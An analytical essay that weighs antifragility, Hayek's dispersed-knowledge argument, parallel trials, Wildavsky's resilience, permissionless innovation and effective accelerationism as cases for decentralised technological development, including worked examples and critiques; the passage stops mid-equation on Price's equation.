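# Antifragility and variance as arguments for decentralised technological development

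## What antifragility and variance mean

Antifragility is the property of gaining from disorder. An antifragile thing does better on average when its surroundings become more volatile, and its losses stay bounded. Nassim Nicholas Taleb, a former options trader who writes on risk, coined the word in 2012 because he could find no exact opposite of "fragile". In a passage of his book reproduced on the website Farnam Street, he says the property is behind evolution and technological innovation, among other things. The idea has since been used to argue that societies should keep technological development decentralised, so that many actors decide for themselves what to build and release, and no one can forbid it in advance. That argument also draws on older ideas, chiefly evolutionary theory and the economist Friedrich Hayek's account of knowledge scattered among millions of people. Critics reply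 that the argument fails wherever a single trial can do irreversible harm to everyone.

The argument starts from the premise that nobody can predict well which technologies will work or what will happen once people use them. A wide spread of trials will therefore turn up good designs that no plan would have contained. Most trials fail, but each failure does little harm and others learn from it. The conclusion is that many actors should be free to try.

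*A World of Views* (2014), an essay on technology and society, contains a version of the argument's opening steps. It argues that because nobody can anticipate every weak point in a complex society, strengthening the known ones is a poor strategy, and it would be better to find arrangements in which local failures make the whole stronger. The argument depends most on the premise that failures do little harm and teach useful lessons. These are two separate claims, since a failure can do little harm and teach nobody anything, or teach a great deal but do ruinous harm.

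A complex adaptive system consists of many interacting parts that change their behaviour in response to results, as in ecosystems and economies. Selection is any process that keeps and copies some variants and drops others, whether through predators, customers or engineers. A fitness landscape pictures search as terrain, where each possible design is a place and its quality is the height of the ground (researchers also build these landscapes as simulation models, discussed later). A designer who accepts only improvements will climb the nearest hill and stop at the top, even if a mountain stands across the valley. To reach the mountain, somebody has to try designs that look worse than the current one. Search therefore involves a trade-off between exploitation, which means using the best option known, and exploration, which means trying unknown options, for example through trials with wide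 variance.

### How volatility can raise an average

Taleb and Douady (2012), in *Mathematical Definition, Mapping, and Detection of (Anti)Fragility*, formally define a thing as fragile if it suffers from variability beyond some breaking point, and antifragile if it benefits from variability. A coffee cup is fragile because one hard knock does far more damage than a hundred taps with the same total force. They argue that anything still unbroken must, to some degree, be harmed disproportionately by large shocks. If a one-millimetre jump did a proportional share of the damage of a thirty-foot fall, the small impacts of touching objects and walking around a room would kill a person within hours.

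A bet that wins or loses 1 with equal probability averages zero, and so does a bet that wins or loses 10. If losses are capped at 1 but the odds and gains stay the same, the small bet still averages zero, while the large one wins 10 or loses 1 and so averages 4.5. If gains are capped at 1 instead, the large bet averages minus 4.5.

Write x for the result of the coin toss and f(x) for what the player receives. With capped losses the payoff f is convex, which means that it gains more from a good surprise than it loses from an equally large bad one. With capped gains it is concave, and the reverse holds. Jensen's inequality, which dates from 1906, is the general rule. For a convex f,

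average of f(x) ≥ f(average of x).

In the large bet with capped losses, the left-hand side is 4.5 and the right-hand side is f(0), or 0. The inequality reverses for a concave payoff. Taleb (2018), in *(Anti)Fragility and Convex Responses in Medicine*, connects this to variance, adding that a wider even bet does at least as well as a narrower one as long as the payoff stays convex over the whole range. The player with capped losses gains from volatility without learning anything, so Jensen's inequality can support the claim that failures with small losses are worth having, but not the claim that they are instructive.

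Outside casinos, people rarely know the payoff function, but they can test its shape without estimating any probabilities. Taleb and Douady imagine a government that expects unemployment of 9% and a deficit of 200 billion. At 8% unemployment the deficit would be 75 billion, and at 10% it would be 550 billion. The average of those two deficits is 312.5 billion, far worse than the forecast, although average unemployment is still 9%. This asymmetry is enough to show that the payoff is concave.

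Their formal definition makes the role of extreme losses explicit. Choose a centre for the outcomes and a breaking point K well below it. Let s be the average shortfall below the centre, with every outcome above the centre counting as zero. Let T(K) be the part of that shortfall that comes from outcomes worse than K. Then, in simplified symbols,

fragility at K = change in T(K) ÷ change in s.

Something is fragile at a breaking point K if a slightly wider spread on the bad side adds a great deal of harm beyond K. It is robust if the ratio of added harm to added spread stays under a chosen limit at K and at every lower level.

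To be antifragile, a payoff must be robust on the loss side and, over some range of gains, respond to extra spread at least as strongly as a straight-line payoff would. Taleb and Douady call antifragility "not quite the mirror image of fragility" because it also requires "absence of fragility in the left tail", the region of extreme losses. Expressing antifragility therefore takes at least two numbers, while one can be enough for fragility.

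They sort all payoffs into four types. In the table, a fat tail means that extreme outcomes carry a lot of weight, and a thin tail means that they carry little. The last column lists the nearest equivalent among the bets.

| Type | Losses | Gains | Shape of payoff | Nearest bet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fragile (type 1) | Fat tail | Fat tail | Concave for losses, convex for gains | Both sides open |
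| Fragile (type 2) | Fat tail | Thin tail | Concave | Gains capped, losses open |
| Robust | Thin tail | Thin tail | Convex for losses, concave for gains | Both sides capped |
| Antifragile | Thin tail | Fat tail | Convex | Losses capped, gains open |

The condition on losses matters because a convex payoff can have a good average and still ruin the player. Suppose a bet doubles every gain and leaves every loss as it is, which makes the payoff convex. The small bet now averages 0.5 and the large one 5, so on averages alone the player should want more spread. But a player who owns 5 units has an even chance of losing everything on the first toss of the large bet and being unable to keep playing. *Working With Convex Responses* (Taleb and West, 2023) gives the reason for the extra condition: "to do well one must first survive". Taleb and Douady's paper also uses trial and error "with bounded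 error and open payoff" as an example of robustness. The example assumes that errors are bounded, and whether they are for a given technology is an empirical question.

Taleb and West also limit antifragility to a particular source of randomness and range of variation. Many systems have an S-shaped response, which is convex near the bottom, where each increase in input has a larger effect than the last, and concave near the top. Such a system gains from variation in the lower range and loses from it in the upper range, so a description of it as antifragile should state the range.

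### Three things called variance

In arguments for decentralisation, "variance" tends to cover three different things. Volatility in the environment is how much conditions fluctuate. Diversity among trials is how much the designs differ from one another. Dispersal of authority is how many people can start a trial without asking permission.

Taleb's vocabulary makes these ideas easy to merge. He and Douady list fifteen items in a "disorder cluster", including uncertainty, volatility, time, error and the dispersion of outcomes. Taleb and West add that a system that responds positively to one item responds positively to all the others. That is a strong claim even for these fifteen items. More importantly, every item describes conditions, knowledge or results rather than who makes decisions.

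A system can be antifragile and its treatment highly varied even when one person makes all the decisions, as an example from medicine shows. *A concept of antifragility for dynamical systems* (Sontag, 2024) considers a tumour whose growth rate depends on the dose of a drug. A doctor can alternate high and low doses or give the average dose throughout, using the same total amount of the drug. If the growth rate is a concave function of the dose, alternation leaves a smaller tumour, and if it is convex, the steady dose does. In the concave case, the patient benefits from widely varying doses, although one doctor sets the whole schedule. Who benefits from the variation also depends on the curve, since alternating doses help the tumour when the growth rate is convex.

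Authority can also be widely dispersed while the trials hardly differ, as when a hundred independent firms all copy the same successful design. Volatile surroundings do not by themselves produce variety either. Taleb and Douady's examples of fragility include the hidden risk of famine in a population that depends on a single crop.

The link between volatility and diversity has better support. Wickman, Klausmeier and Litchman, ecologists at Michigan State University, modelled hypothetical species whose members differed in how well they suited a given environment. The university's *Beyond climate resilience* reports that these species outcompeted more uniform ones once rainfall or temperature began to fluctuate. If technology resembles the models, an unpredictable future is a reason to want diverse trials. This supports dispersed authority only if a central body with a large budget would fail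 to produce or tolerate the same diversity. The argument from dispersed knowledge is largely an attempt to show that it would fail.

### Fragile parts, antifragile wholes

A whole can be antifragile while its parts are fragile. Cultivating Leadership (2013), a consultancy's blog, repeats Taleb's example that any single restaurant is likely to go out of business, yet restaurants as a group improve over time because shocks close some of them and the others carry on. By the same reasoning, the economy improves as individual firms fail. Taleb and Douady make the same point about natural selection, which they call "particularly antifragile". They say a more volatile environment favours robust species and removes those whose advantage depended on stable conditions.

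The ecologists' models offer a cleaner case because a model lets us measure the parts and the whole separately. As the yearly swings between warm and cold grew, some species of phytoplankton, the drifting organisms at the base of the marine food web, produced less biomass, but the community as a whole produced more. Whether productivity was antifragile depended on what limited the organisms' numbers, and one measure of performance could improve under fluctuation while another got worse. In *Antifragility*, Wickman, Klausmeier and Litchman (2026) therefore argue for the concept but also warn against misapplying it.

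Restaurants improve as a group because they fail separately and surviving cooks can see what went wrong next door, so the example applies to technology only where the same is true. If one bad recipe could close every restaurant in the country, no group would be left to improve. Taleb's own precautionary principle, which is part of the case against decentralised development, starts from the possibility of such a total failure. The group's improvement also doesn't help the owner who went bankrupt. Someone bears the loss from each failed trial, and with restaurants it is mostly the person who chose to run the trial.

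### Testing for antifragility

*Antifragility as a complex system's response to perturbations, volatility, and time* (Axenie, López-Corona and colleagues, 2023) reviews attempts to apply the definition to traffic control, robotics, cancer therapy and pest management. Road traffic is one of its fragile cases. At a busy junction in central London, delays rose more and more steeply as the flow of cars increased, so an uneven flow causes more delay than a steady one with the same average. Axenie and colleagues write that one has to specify a system's environment, objectives and payoff function before asking whether it is antifragile, and that the answer can change with the measure one picks. This is manageable for a junction, where nearly everyone agrees that delay is bad, but there is no agreed measure of "technological progress".

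Flowerday, Papa and Flowerday (2026), in *Beyond Resilience*, propose a stricter test, designed for the security of power grids, factories and other infrastructure. A system has to pass on two counts:

- Jensen gain: its average performance under varying stress is higher than its performance under the average stress.
- Post-disruption gain: after it has adapted to a disruption, it performs better under the same stress than it did before.

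In their worked example, a system's performance under a stress e is 1 − 0.3e², where e is equally likely to take any value between −0.5 and 0.5. Average performance is 0.975, compared with 1 under no stress, so the Jensen gain is −0.025 and the system is fragile. After an adaptation, performance becomes 1 + 0.2e². The Jensen gain rises to about 0.017, and the new system outperforms the old one by 0.5e² at any stress e.

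The capped bet fails on the second count, which requires that something in the system has changed for the better. This is much closer to what people mean when they say that an economy learns from failed firms, but it is also harder to show. Flowerday and colleagues examined 14 periods of simulated attack on an industrial control system and found that the disturbance tended to shrink from one period to the next. They decline to call this learning, since the attacks may have differed in kind and no one had recorded an adaptation and then repeated the same attack. They claim only that the ingredients of a test can be measured. An equivalent test for a whole economy would need comparable shocks before and after an adaptation, and these seldom occur.

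Some critics doubt that the word was needed. Kovalenko and Sornette (2012), in *Dynamical Diagnosis and Solutions for Resilient Natural and Social Systems*, call the concept "misleading". They argue that the older theory of adaptive systems already covers the benefits of stress, and that what Taleb calls antifragile is only built to benefit from particular stressors and remains vulnerable to others. Their own measure of resilience includes how far and for how long a system declines after a shock, how long it takes to recover, and the level it then reaches, which may be higher than where it started. The management writer Dave Snowden, in The Cynefin Co's *Comfort & resilience* (2021), similarly sees no need to divide things into fragile and antifragile. He compares a sea wall, which is robust until the water exceeds its design limit and then fails catastrophically, with a salt marsh, which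 is resilient because it survives by changing.

*Ecosystem antifragility* (2020) gives the usual reply for ecology, that resilience means withstanding stress and antifragility means benefiting from it. This doesn't quite answer Kovalenko and Sornette, who already allow resilient systems to end up better off. But their broad use of the term leads to an inconsistency. At its highest level, their resilience includes transformation into a completely different structure, yet about a page later they equate resilience with the stress a system can bear "without a considerable transformation". A narrower word for gains from variability therefore has some use, if only because one can check the sign of a Jensen gain.

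Their complaint about particular stressors is harder to answer, and defenders of the concept largely concede it. Flowerday and colleagues write that the same configuration may be antifragile to one kind of disturbance and fragile to another. An industry might thrive on bankruptcies and changes in taste but have no defence against a fault in a component that every firm uses.

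## The case from dispersed knowledge and trial and error

The economic case for leaving diverse trials to many separate actors is that no single authority could know enough to choose the trials well. Friedrich Hayek developed the core of this argument in reply to socialist economists of the 1930s, who thought a well-informed planning board could set prices and production targets for a whole economy. The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky later applied similar reasoning to safety, and the policy analyst Adam Thierer applied it to the regulation of new technology.

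### Hayek on who should plan

Hayek (1945) argues in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* that if one mind knew everyone's preferences and all the available resources, finding the best use of those resources would be a problem of logic that economists had already solved. In reality, each person holds only a few pieces of this information, which are incomplete and often contradict one another. For Hayek, anyone who decides how to use resources is planning, so the dispute is over whether one authority should plan for the whole economy or many people should plan separately, in competition. He thinks the answer depends mainly on which arrangement makes fuller use of what people know.

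Who is best informed depends on the kind of knowledge. Hayek grants that a body of well-chosen experts may have the best command of scientific knowledge, although somebody still has to choose the experts. But they lack knowledge of particular circumstances, which other people use to make a living. A shipper fills cargo ships that would otherwise sail half empty, and an estate agent knows about short-lived opportunities.

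Hayek thinks that if these people reported what they know to a central office, the most useful part would get lost. To compile statistics, officials have to lump together things that differ in location or quality, and those differences may be what matters for a decision. Circumstances also keep changing. Even a large mechanised factory depends on constant small adjustments, such as turning to another supplier when one fails to deliver. Hayek concludes that decisions must be left to the "man on the spot".

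The man on the spot knows his local circumstances but little about the rest of the economy. Hayek's answer is the price system. If a source of tin disappears, or somebody finds a profitable new use for it, the price rises, so users economise and turn to substitutes, which become scarcer in turn. Tens of thousands of people adjust in the right direction, although hardly any of them know what happened and nobody has given an order. A central planner would need to know both the local facts and their consequences everywhere else, while the user of tin needs only the local facts and a price.

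### Competition as a way of finding things out

Most of this concerns knowledge that somebody already has, but new technology also depends on facts that nobody knows yet. Witt (2013), in *Competition as an Ambiguous Discovery Procedure*, identifies two claims in Hayek's case for free markets, that competition makes the best use of dispersed knowledge and that it creates new knowledge through innovation.

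Hayek developed the second claim in a 1968 lecture, translated into English as *Competition as a Discovery Procedure* (Hayek, 2002). He points out that holding a sporting contest would be absurd if we knew in advance who would win. Market competition is likewise worthwhile only where its results are unpredictable. If they are unpredictable, no planner can aim at them beforehand, and some people who made plans are bound to be disappointed.

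The lecture also explains more fully why people cannot simply report what they know. A person could describe only some of his skills to a government agency. Much of his knowledge is an ability to spot certain conditions, and he can use it effectively only when the market shows him what people want and how urgently. Other writers call know-how that people cannot fully put into words "tacit" knowledge. The word does not appear in the 1945 essay, although people often attribute the idea to it.

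Hayek concedes that an economy would produce more if somebody could enter everyone's knowledge into a central computer. But he thinks it unfair to judge markets against an ideal that no known method can reach. In his view, the proper comparison is with the available alternatives, such as an economy in which only producers approved by the authorities may make a given good.

Hayek's lecture can prove only a limited amount about technology. He admits that nobody can check how well competition discovers facts in the cases that matter, because the observer would already have to know those facts. We can only compare societies that rely on competition with societies that do not. Hayek believes history clearly shows that competitive societies do better, and we can test that claim against the record of planned economies.

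Hayek also expressly sets aside the role of competition in technological progress. He comes closest to discussing it in a passage on poorer countries, where he argues that habits change only when a few people try new methods and make it necessary for the rest to imitate them. If the majority can stop the few from experimenting, the discovery process fails. This reasoning could also apply to inventors, but it would need further support, because some of what inventors need to learn is not the kind of knowledge he had in mind. Whether a drug damages the liver, for example, is a general fact of the kind that Hayek assigned to science, and in 1945 he allowed that experts might know such facts best. His argument applies more directly to whether people will want a product and what they will do with it.

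### What parallel trials are worth

In 1961 the economist Richard Nelson gave a more exact reason for running several trials at once. If engineers cannot tell beforehand which design will be best, a sponsor can start several, learn from the early stages and keep only the best.

Suppose that the quality of designs follows a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and that the trials are independent. Then

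expected quality of the best of n trials = μ + eₙσ,

where eₙ is a number that depends only on how many trials there are. The last two columns of the table assume a mean quality of 50.

| Trials | eₙ | Expected best, σ = 10 | Expected best, σ = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 65 | 81 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 75 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 82 | 115 |

With the narrower spread, the first nine extra trials add about 15 points, the next ninety add 10 and the next nine hundred add only 7. Widening the spread does not have diminishing returns, because doubling σ doubles the gain over the mean. Ten trials of widely varying designs do almost as well as a thousand trials of similar ones. Losses are again capped, because the sponsor discards the bad designs and pays only for trying them.

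The calculation assumes that the sponsor can discard the other nine designs. The worst of ten designs lies as far below the mean as the best lies above it, which matters a great deal if people have to live with the worst one. The sponsor must also be able to recognise the best design, and the designs must not all share the same mistakes. If the correlation between any two of them is 0.75, the gain halves, and the expected best of ten falls from 65 to about 58.

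Nelson asked how many competing designs a single sponsor should fund. His reasoning therefore supports decentralisation only when combined with something like Hayek's claim that one sponsor's view of what is worth trying will be narrower or worse informed than the views of many.

### Wildavsky on safety

Wildavsky argued, most fully in his 1988 book *Searching for Safety*, that although the errors in trial and error hurt people, preventing errors can hurt more people. The book's chapter *Anticipation versus Resilience* contrasts two strategies. Anticipation means that a central mind tries to predict dangers and prevent them before they do damage, as when a government forbids the sale of a drug. Resilience is the capacity to cope with unexpected dangers after they appear. His example is a biomedical industry that can create new drugs for new diseases.

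*Trial Without Error* (Wildavsky, 1979), a letter about the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, argues against the demand that nobody try anything without a guarantee against error. Wildavsky thinks the steam engine would never have met that demand. People who must know how something will turn out before they try it can do nothing new. Fewer trials also leave fewer mistakes to learn from, so more errors stay uncorrected. First models are rarely reliable, and later ones become safer because users of the first found the faults.

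The letter also connects safety with decentralisation. Possible harms far outnumber those that have happened, so guarding against all of them is extremely expensive. Small producers cannot afford this, and risk becomes concentrated in large organisations that respond slowly and uniformly. Unexpected failures are then more likely to be catastrophic, partly because prevention has used up resources that society needs for recovery. For energy, Wildavsky recommended a variety of sources and said he would want to limit nuclear power if it looked likely to dominate the industry.

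Precautions against one risk can also push people towards a worse one. In *When Safety Becomes Dangerous*, a favourable review of the book for Reason, Walter Olson gives the example of precautions that raise air fares, so that more people drive between cities. He adds that wealth makes people safer. By one estimate he quotes, a 15% rise in income reduces risk for a 45-year-old manufacturing worker about as much as removing every hazard from his workplace. If that is roughly right, an expensive safety rule can cause more deaths than it prevents. But this does not show that untested innovation makes people safer overall, because that depends on how much wealth and how much harm a given technology produces.

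In his review *Hazards, Risks, and Enterprise*, the sociologist Short (1990) describes Wildavsky's "rule of sacrifice", which holds that the stability of the whole depends on risk-taking and instability in its parts. The rule closely resembles Taleb's later point about restaurants, and it does not specify who gets sacrificed. Short objects that Wildavsky counts total benefits and harms but gives little weight to fairness, and that vague future benefits are unlikely to reassure people who may be injured by others' errors. He also thinks Wildavsky gives trial and error too much credit. Governments' monitoring of public health helped lower death rates, and that monitoring is partly anticipation.

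Wildavsky generally preferred resilience, but he thought anticipation was the better strategy when people know what will go wrong, when, and how to prevent it. His 1979 letter also recommends guarding against the most likely or most dangerous evils. *The Prophylactic Presidency* (Wildavsky and Weiner, 1978) adds that if the slightest error could spread through a system and cause a catastrophe, people need to anticipate the difficulties from which they could not recover. The first exception depends on good knowledge and the second on the size of the possible loss, so a danger can meet the second condition without meeting the first. It is then hard to say what Wildavsky's general preference for resilience implies.

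### Permissionless innovation

In *Permissionless Innovation*, which he says was inspired by *Searching for Safety*, Thierer (2016) turned this preference into a rule about who has to prove what. He asks whether the creators of a new technology should need officials' approval before they release it. Under what he calls the precautionary principle, they must first prove that it will do no harm. Under permissionless innovation, they may release it unless somebody makes a compelling case that it will seriously harm society, and people deal with any problems later. In a 2020 passage that Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the Day* (2025) reproduces, he compares this to treating innovations as "innocent until proven guilty".

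The burden of proof matters most when neither side can prove its case, which is usually true of a new technology if Hayek and Wildavsky are right. Thierer's position also has the advantage that a trial produces evidence about whether the technology is harmful, while a ban does not. Reason's *Beyond Permissionless Innovation* quotes his example of planes, trains and automobiles. A strict precautionary rule would have banned all of them because they were dangerous at first, but they became safer through trial and error.

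Thierer's main example is the Internet. Commercial use was banned until the early 1990s, and a 1982 handbook from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology warned students that sending email for profit over the ARPAnet, the Internet's predecessor, was illegal. Once the US government lifted the restriction, online shops, search engines and social networks followed. Thierer infers that the restriction had done a lot of harm, although almost nobody had noticed, because people do not miss services they have never seen. This is good evidence for letting people use a technology freely, but weaker evidence about how to develop one, since the network was developed under government sponsorship.

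Thierer accepts that precaution is sometimes necessary, when a rigorous cost-benefit analysis supports it in the particular case. This makes his rule more reasonable but less decisive, because the analysis requires estimates of harm, and the argument began from the premise that nobody can estimate harm well. His choice between two defaults also leaves out intermediate rules, such as allowing small trials freely and requiring permission only for wide release.

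### Harms without a price

The tin example works because somebody owns the tin and charges for it. If a smelter poisons a river that nobody owns, the damage does not raise the price of tin, and buyers elsewhere go on using too much. Economists call this kind of unpriced harm an externality. The people who live by the river have the sort of local knowledge that Hayek valued, but no price conveys it to buyers. His 1945 essay gives a strong reason to think that competing firms will find out what their customers want, but it does not discuss harm to third parties and gives no reason to think that firms will take account of it.

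A defender can reply that courts can make companies pay for harm afterwards. Thierer relies largely on this reply, citing lawsuits over defective products and invasions of privacy, along with existing safety rules. It is a reasonable answer for local and visible injuries. But Short reports that liability law has not effectively deterred companies from causing latent injuries, which show up long after exposure. A company also cannot pay more than it and its insurers own, so the threat of a lawsuit does little to discourage it from taking a small chance of causing an enormous loss.

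Wildavsky's view of the courts makes this reply harder to use. According to Short, he complained that American courts had largely replaced fault with strict liability, under which a firm may have to pay even if it was not careless. He argued that this leads firms to keep new products off the market, so the law works like advance regulation. He may be right, but the case for letting innovators proceed without permission weakens if they have to pay less for the harm they cause.

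### Could the centre acquire the knowledge?

Hayek's argument also depends on what knowledge can be communicated, and technology may change that. *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, 2025) models how advanced AI could shift the best place for decisions towards the centre. Its simplest case has a headquarters and two local managers, who might each run a café. A manager can put effort into learning the neighbourhood's tastes, but no contract can specify this effort in advance, so everyone bargains over the income afterwards. A manager who owns her ovens could carry on alone if the bargaining failed, so she gets a better deal and has more reason to make the effort.

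Let v be the extra value that her effort creates when she and headquarters run her café together. If headquarters directs both cafés' equipment, coordination multiplies this value by λ. If she works alone, she keeps only a fraction α of it. Leaving out a term that is the same in both cases, her reward for extra effort is

- λv/6 if headquarters owns the equipment
- v/6 + αv/2 if she owns her own.

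Central ownership gives the manager a stronger incentive when λ > 1 + 3α. It never weakens headquarters' own incentives, so this condition is enough to make central ownership the better arrangement. If the manager could keep a fifth of the value on her own (α = 0.2), coordination would have to raise the value of effort by more than 60% to meet the condition.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig add Hayek's assumption that managers cannot pass on their local knowledge. Headquarters then cannot use the second café's ovens without that café's manager, so owning them adds nothing to its dealings with the first café's manager. λ no longer matters, and it is always better for the managers to own the equipment. AI could reverse this result by turning local know-how into data that headquarters can hold, for example by learning from records of how skilled employees work. The condition λ > 1 + 3α would then apply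 again.

A second obstacle is that headquarters can attend to only so much. If it can process K out of N cafés, centralisation is better when

λ > (N/K) × [1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1)].

With 100 cafés and α at 0.2, centralisation outperforms decentralisation if λ is above 12 when headquarters can follow ten cafés, or above about 1.2 when it can follow all 100. These conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so centralisation may also do better at lower values of λ.

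Retailing offers some precedents. In the 1980s, Mrs. Fields Cookies' headquarters used a computer system to tell its shops when to mix dough and hand out free samples. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also report that the four largest American retailers' share of sales rose from under 15% in the 1970s to over 40%. Much of that rise came before modern AI, and they acknowledge that past trends may not predict the effects of more powerful systems. They also list factors that favour local decisions, including rare situations with little data and delays in communication. They allow that local decision-making may do better in periods of innovation or uncertainty, which is a large exception when the subject is new technology.

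Hayek's later lecture suggests a deeper reply, that a headquarters can collect only knowledge that already exists, and some knowledge arises only when people act and compete. Past sales records, for example, can't show demand for a product that nobody has offered. The café model includes effort spent on learning, and Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that local ownership still gives managers a stronger reason to make that effort. But everyone in the model knows what the effort will yield, whereas in Hayek's account the purpose of competition is to find that out.

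The reply shows that someone has to run trials, but not that the trials need many owners. A headquarters could offer a new product in ten of its cafés and compare the results, and better AI would probably help it choose and interpret such tests. But it could not so easily test ideas it had already dismissed. An inventor rejected by one company can take the design to a rival or start a firm, but if a single body decides which trials may go ahead, nobody finds out whether its refusals were mistakes.

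## The case from evolution: keep variance high

Supporters of effective accelerationism (e/acc), a movement that favours rapid technological progress with few constraints, object to central control mainly because an authority that can block experiments narrows the range of what people try. Their argument comes from evolution. Populations with little variation adapt slowly and are more likely to die out when conditions change, and e/acc supporters think the same is true of economies, technologies and cultures.

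The movement's founder, Guillaume Verdon, is a Canadian physicist who worked on quantum computing at Google and now runs Extropic, a chip design company. He first wrote under the pseudonym Beff Jezos. *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* (Jezos and bayeslord, 2022) sets out the theory in brief points. Verdon has since explained it at length in two interviews, Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Guillaume Verdon* (December 2023) and Manifold's *Beff Jezos and Effective Accelerationism* (2026), a conversation with the physicist Steve Hsu.

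### Verdon's argument

Verdon told Hsu that the speed at which we cross any fitness landscape is "bounded by the variance", meaning the variance among designs, firms and ideas. He credits the point to theorems by the statistician Ronald Fisher. He also thinks variation protects against surprises. Species carry genetic differences, he argues, because the landscape may shift and a variant that is useless now may be the one that survives. He expects a society that keeps varying its technology, policies and culture to adapt in the same way when conditions change, and a rigid one to fail.

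Verdon thinks markets supply this variation by sending "many walkers" across the landscape of ideas, whereas a central body, however intelligent, can sample only so much of the world. His own company is one of these walkers, trying to build chips that exploit random physical fluctuations instead of suppressing them. He says that somebody has to try such things whether or not they work out. Nelson makes a similar case for parallel trials, but Verdon adds that the people running them should not need anyone's permission.

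Verdon also thinks decentralised systems survive faults better. Noise easily disturbs the parts of a quantum computer, so engineers spread each piece of information over many parts so that damage to one part does not destroy the information. A hierarchy lacks this protection, he told Fridman, because anyone who corrupts a few people at the top controls everything below them. He prefers layers of local control. In a company of 10,000 people, no chief executive, not even an AI, could absorb everyone's reports. Programmers therefore correct their own code during the day, managers check on perhaps five people once a week, and the layers above them deal with larger questions over longer periods.

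Error correction is an awkward model for free development, however. In the simplest scheme, three parts store the same bit and the majority decides. If each part fails independently one time in ten, the majority is wrong only 2.8% of the time. If each fails six times in ten, the majority is wrong 65% of the time, which is worse than relying on a single part. Verdon makes the same point about quantum computers, where adding parts creates more errors than it removes unless the parts are good enough. The scheme also relies on sound parts overruling a faulty one, whereas under decentralised development nobody can overrule a developer in advance. The comparison therefore supports dividing power among bodies that check one another much more than it supports leaving each of them free to act alone.

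Verdon does not want total decentralisation. He told Fridman that "the real optimum is always somewhere in the middle" between centralisation and decentralisation, and that e/acc pushes in one direction because the opposite view was taking over Silicon Valley. In 2026 he told Hsu's colleagues that his views had "evolved" from pure decentralisation towards a balance. He reasons that little information can reach the top, so the top should exert only a little control, as when the US Federal Reserve sets an interest rate and leaves the rest to companies. He still thought that AI should not be regulated for now. If the best arrangement lies in the middle, Verdon has to show that variance is currently too low, and he offers little support for this beyond his impressions of the technology industry.

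### The appeal to thermodynamics

Jezos and bayeslord base all this on physics. The physicist Jeremy England has studied how matter supplied with usable energy can settle into forms that absorb it and give it off as heat. The *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* infer from his work that nature favours larger and smarter civilisations, and describe e/acc as following the "will of the universe". Verdon told Fridman that, according to the laws of physics, the future will statistically be better and grander.

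The inference is weak, for reasons given in *The predictive power of dissipative adaptation*, an essay on the forum LessWrong that finds no mistake in England's derivation. England compares two states in which a system might end up. Other things being equal, the system is more likely to reach the state that involves giving off more heat along the way. But the likelihood also depends on how far each state is from thermal equilibrium, how easily the change could reverse, and how consistent the heat loss is across the possible routes.

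These other factors can outweigh the first. A patch of soil turns about as much sunlight into heat without a tree as with one. Mercury receives roughly as much sunlight in total as the Earth does but has no life. England's result also requires an outside source of energy, and nobody knows of one for the universe as a whole. Scientists still have to study the local chemistry to find out whether life will flourish in a given place.

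Even a proven tendency towards growth would not show that growth is good. Verdon compares his principle to gravity, which people have to obey whether or not they believe in it, though he adds that it is only a statistical statement about the future. If the tendency were as strong as gravity, nobody would need a movement to help it along. Verdon is also inconsistent about prediction. When Fridman asked how likely AI was to kill most people, Verdon answered that the world is too chaotic for anyone to estimate such a probability, which should make him equally doubtful about the growth he predicts. His claims about variance, however, do not depend on thermodynamics.

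### What Fisher's theorem proves

Jezos and bayeslord conclude that a system must keep its variance to stay adaptable. They base this on Fisher's "fundamental theorem of natural selection", published in 1930. In their summary of the theorem, average fitness changes at a rate proportional to the variance in fitness. Fitness here means reproductive success.

In the simplest case every type breeds true, so offspring are exactly like their parents. Write w for the average number of offspring that a type leaves, and w̄ for the mean of w across the population. In each generation, a type's share of the population changes by the factor w ÷ w̄. The next generation's mean is therefore the average of w² divided by w̄. Subtracting the old mean leaves

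rise in mean fitness = variance of w ÷ w̄.

The table applies this to two populations, each with two equally common types.

| Fitness of the two types | Mean | Variance | Rise in one generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 and 1.2 | 1.1 | 0.01 | 0.009 |
| 0.8 and 1.4 | 1.1 | 0.09 | 0.082 |

Tripling the fitness gap between the types makes mean fitness rise nine times as fast, so Verdon is right that variance in fitness sets the speed of adaptation in this kind of population.

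But selection uses up the variance. After ten generations, more than 99% of the second population has a fitness of 1.4, and the mean has almost stopped rising. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) includes a proof that without mutation, mean fitness can rise only to that of the best type already present. The theorem thus describes how fast a population sorts the types it has but doesn't explain where better types come from, although the main benefit Verdon claims for free markets is discovering new things.

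The differences also have to be heritable. *The Price equation program* (2018) divides the variance in fitness into a part that a gene passes on and a part that comes from circumstances, which disappears when they change. Only the inherited part produces a lasting gain. If two-thirds of the variance in the wider population were luck, the lasting rise would be about 0.027 instead of 0.082. Similarly, if a firm prospers because its rival's factory burned down, competitors will gain nothing by copying its methods.

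Variance helps only if selection works. Fisher's theorem assumes that nothing but selection changes the shares of the different types, which *Universal constraints on selection strength in lineage trees* (2020) lists among the theorem's well-known limitations. The better type can die out by chance in a small population, and customers may stay with a worse product because switching is expensive.

Even when all these conditions hold, mean fitness may not rise. Fisher's meaning puzzled biologists until George Price explained in 1972 that the theorem covers only part of the change in mean fitness. As *Universal expressions of population change by the Price equation* (2015) recounts, Fisher measured the effect of selection against the population's initial state. He put everything else into a separate term for changes in the environment, including those caused by selection, such as tougher competitors.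 According to *Wright's adaptive landscape versus Fisher's fundamental theorem* (2011), this term is often negative and the total change in fitness is usually close to zero.

*The Mathematics of Evolution* (2022) shows that the two terms cancel exactly if one measures fitness relative to the population's average, because average relative fitness is always 1. Market share behaves similarly. If every bakery in a town gets better at attracting customers, the average bakery's share of customers stays the same, even though the bread may have improved.

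Whether the bread improves depends on what makes a bakery successful. Fisher's theorem follows from a more general result, Price's equation, which applies to any trait z:

change in mean z = (covariance of w and z) ÷ w̄ + change during copying.

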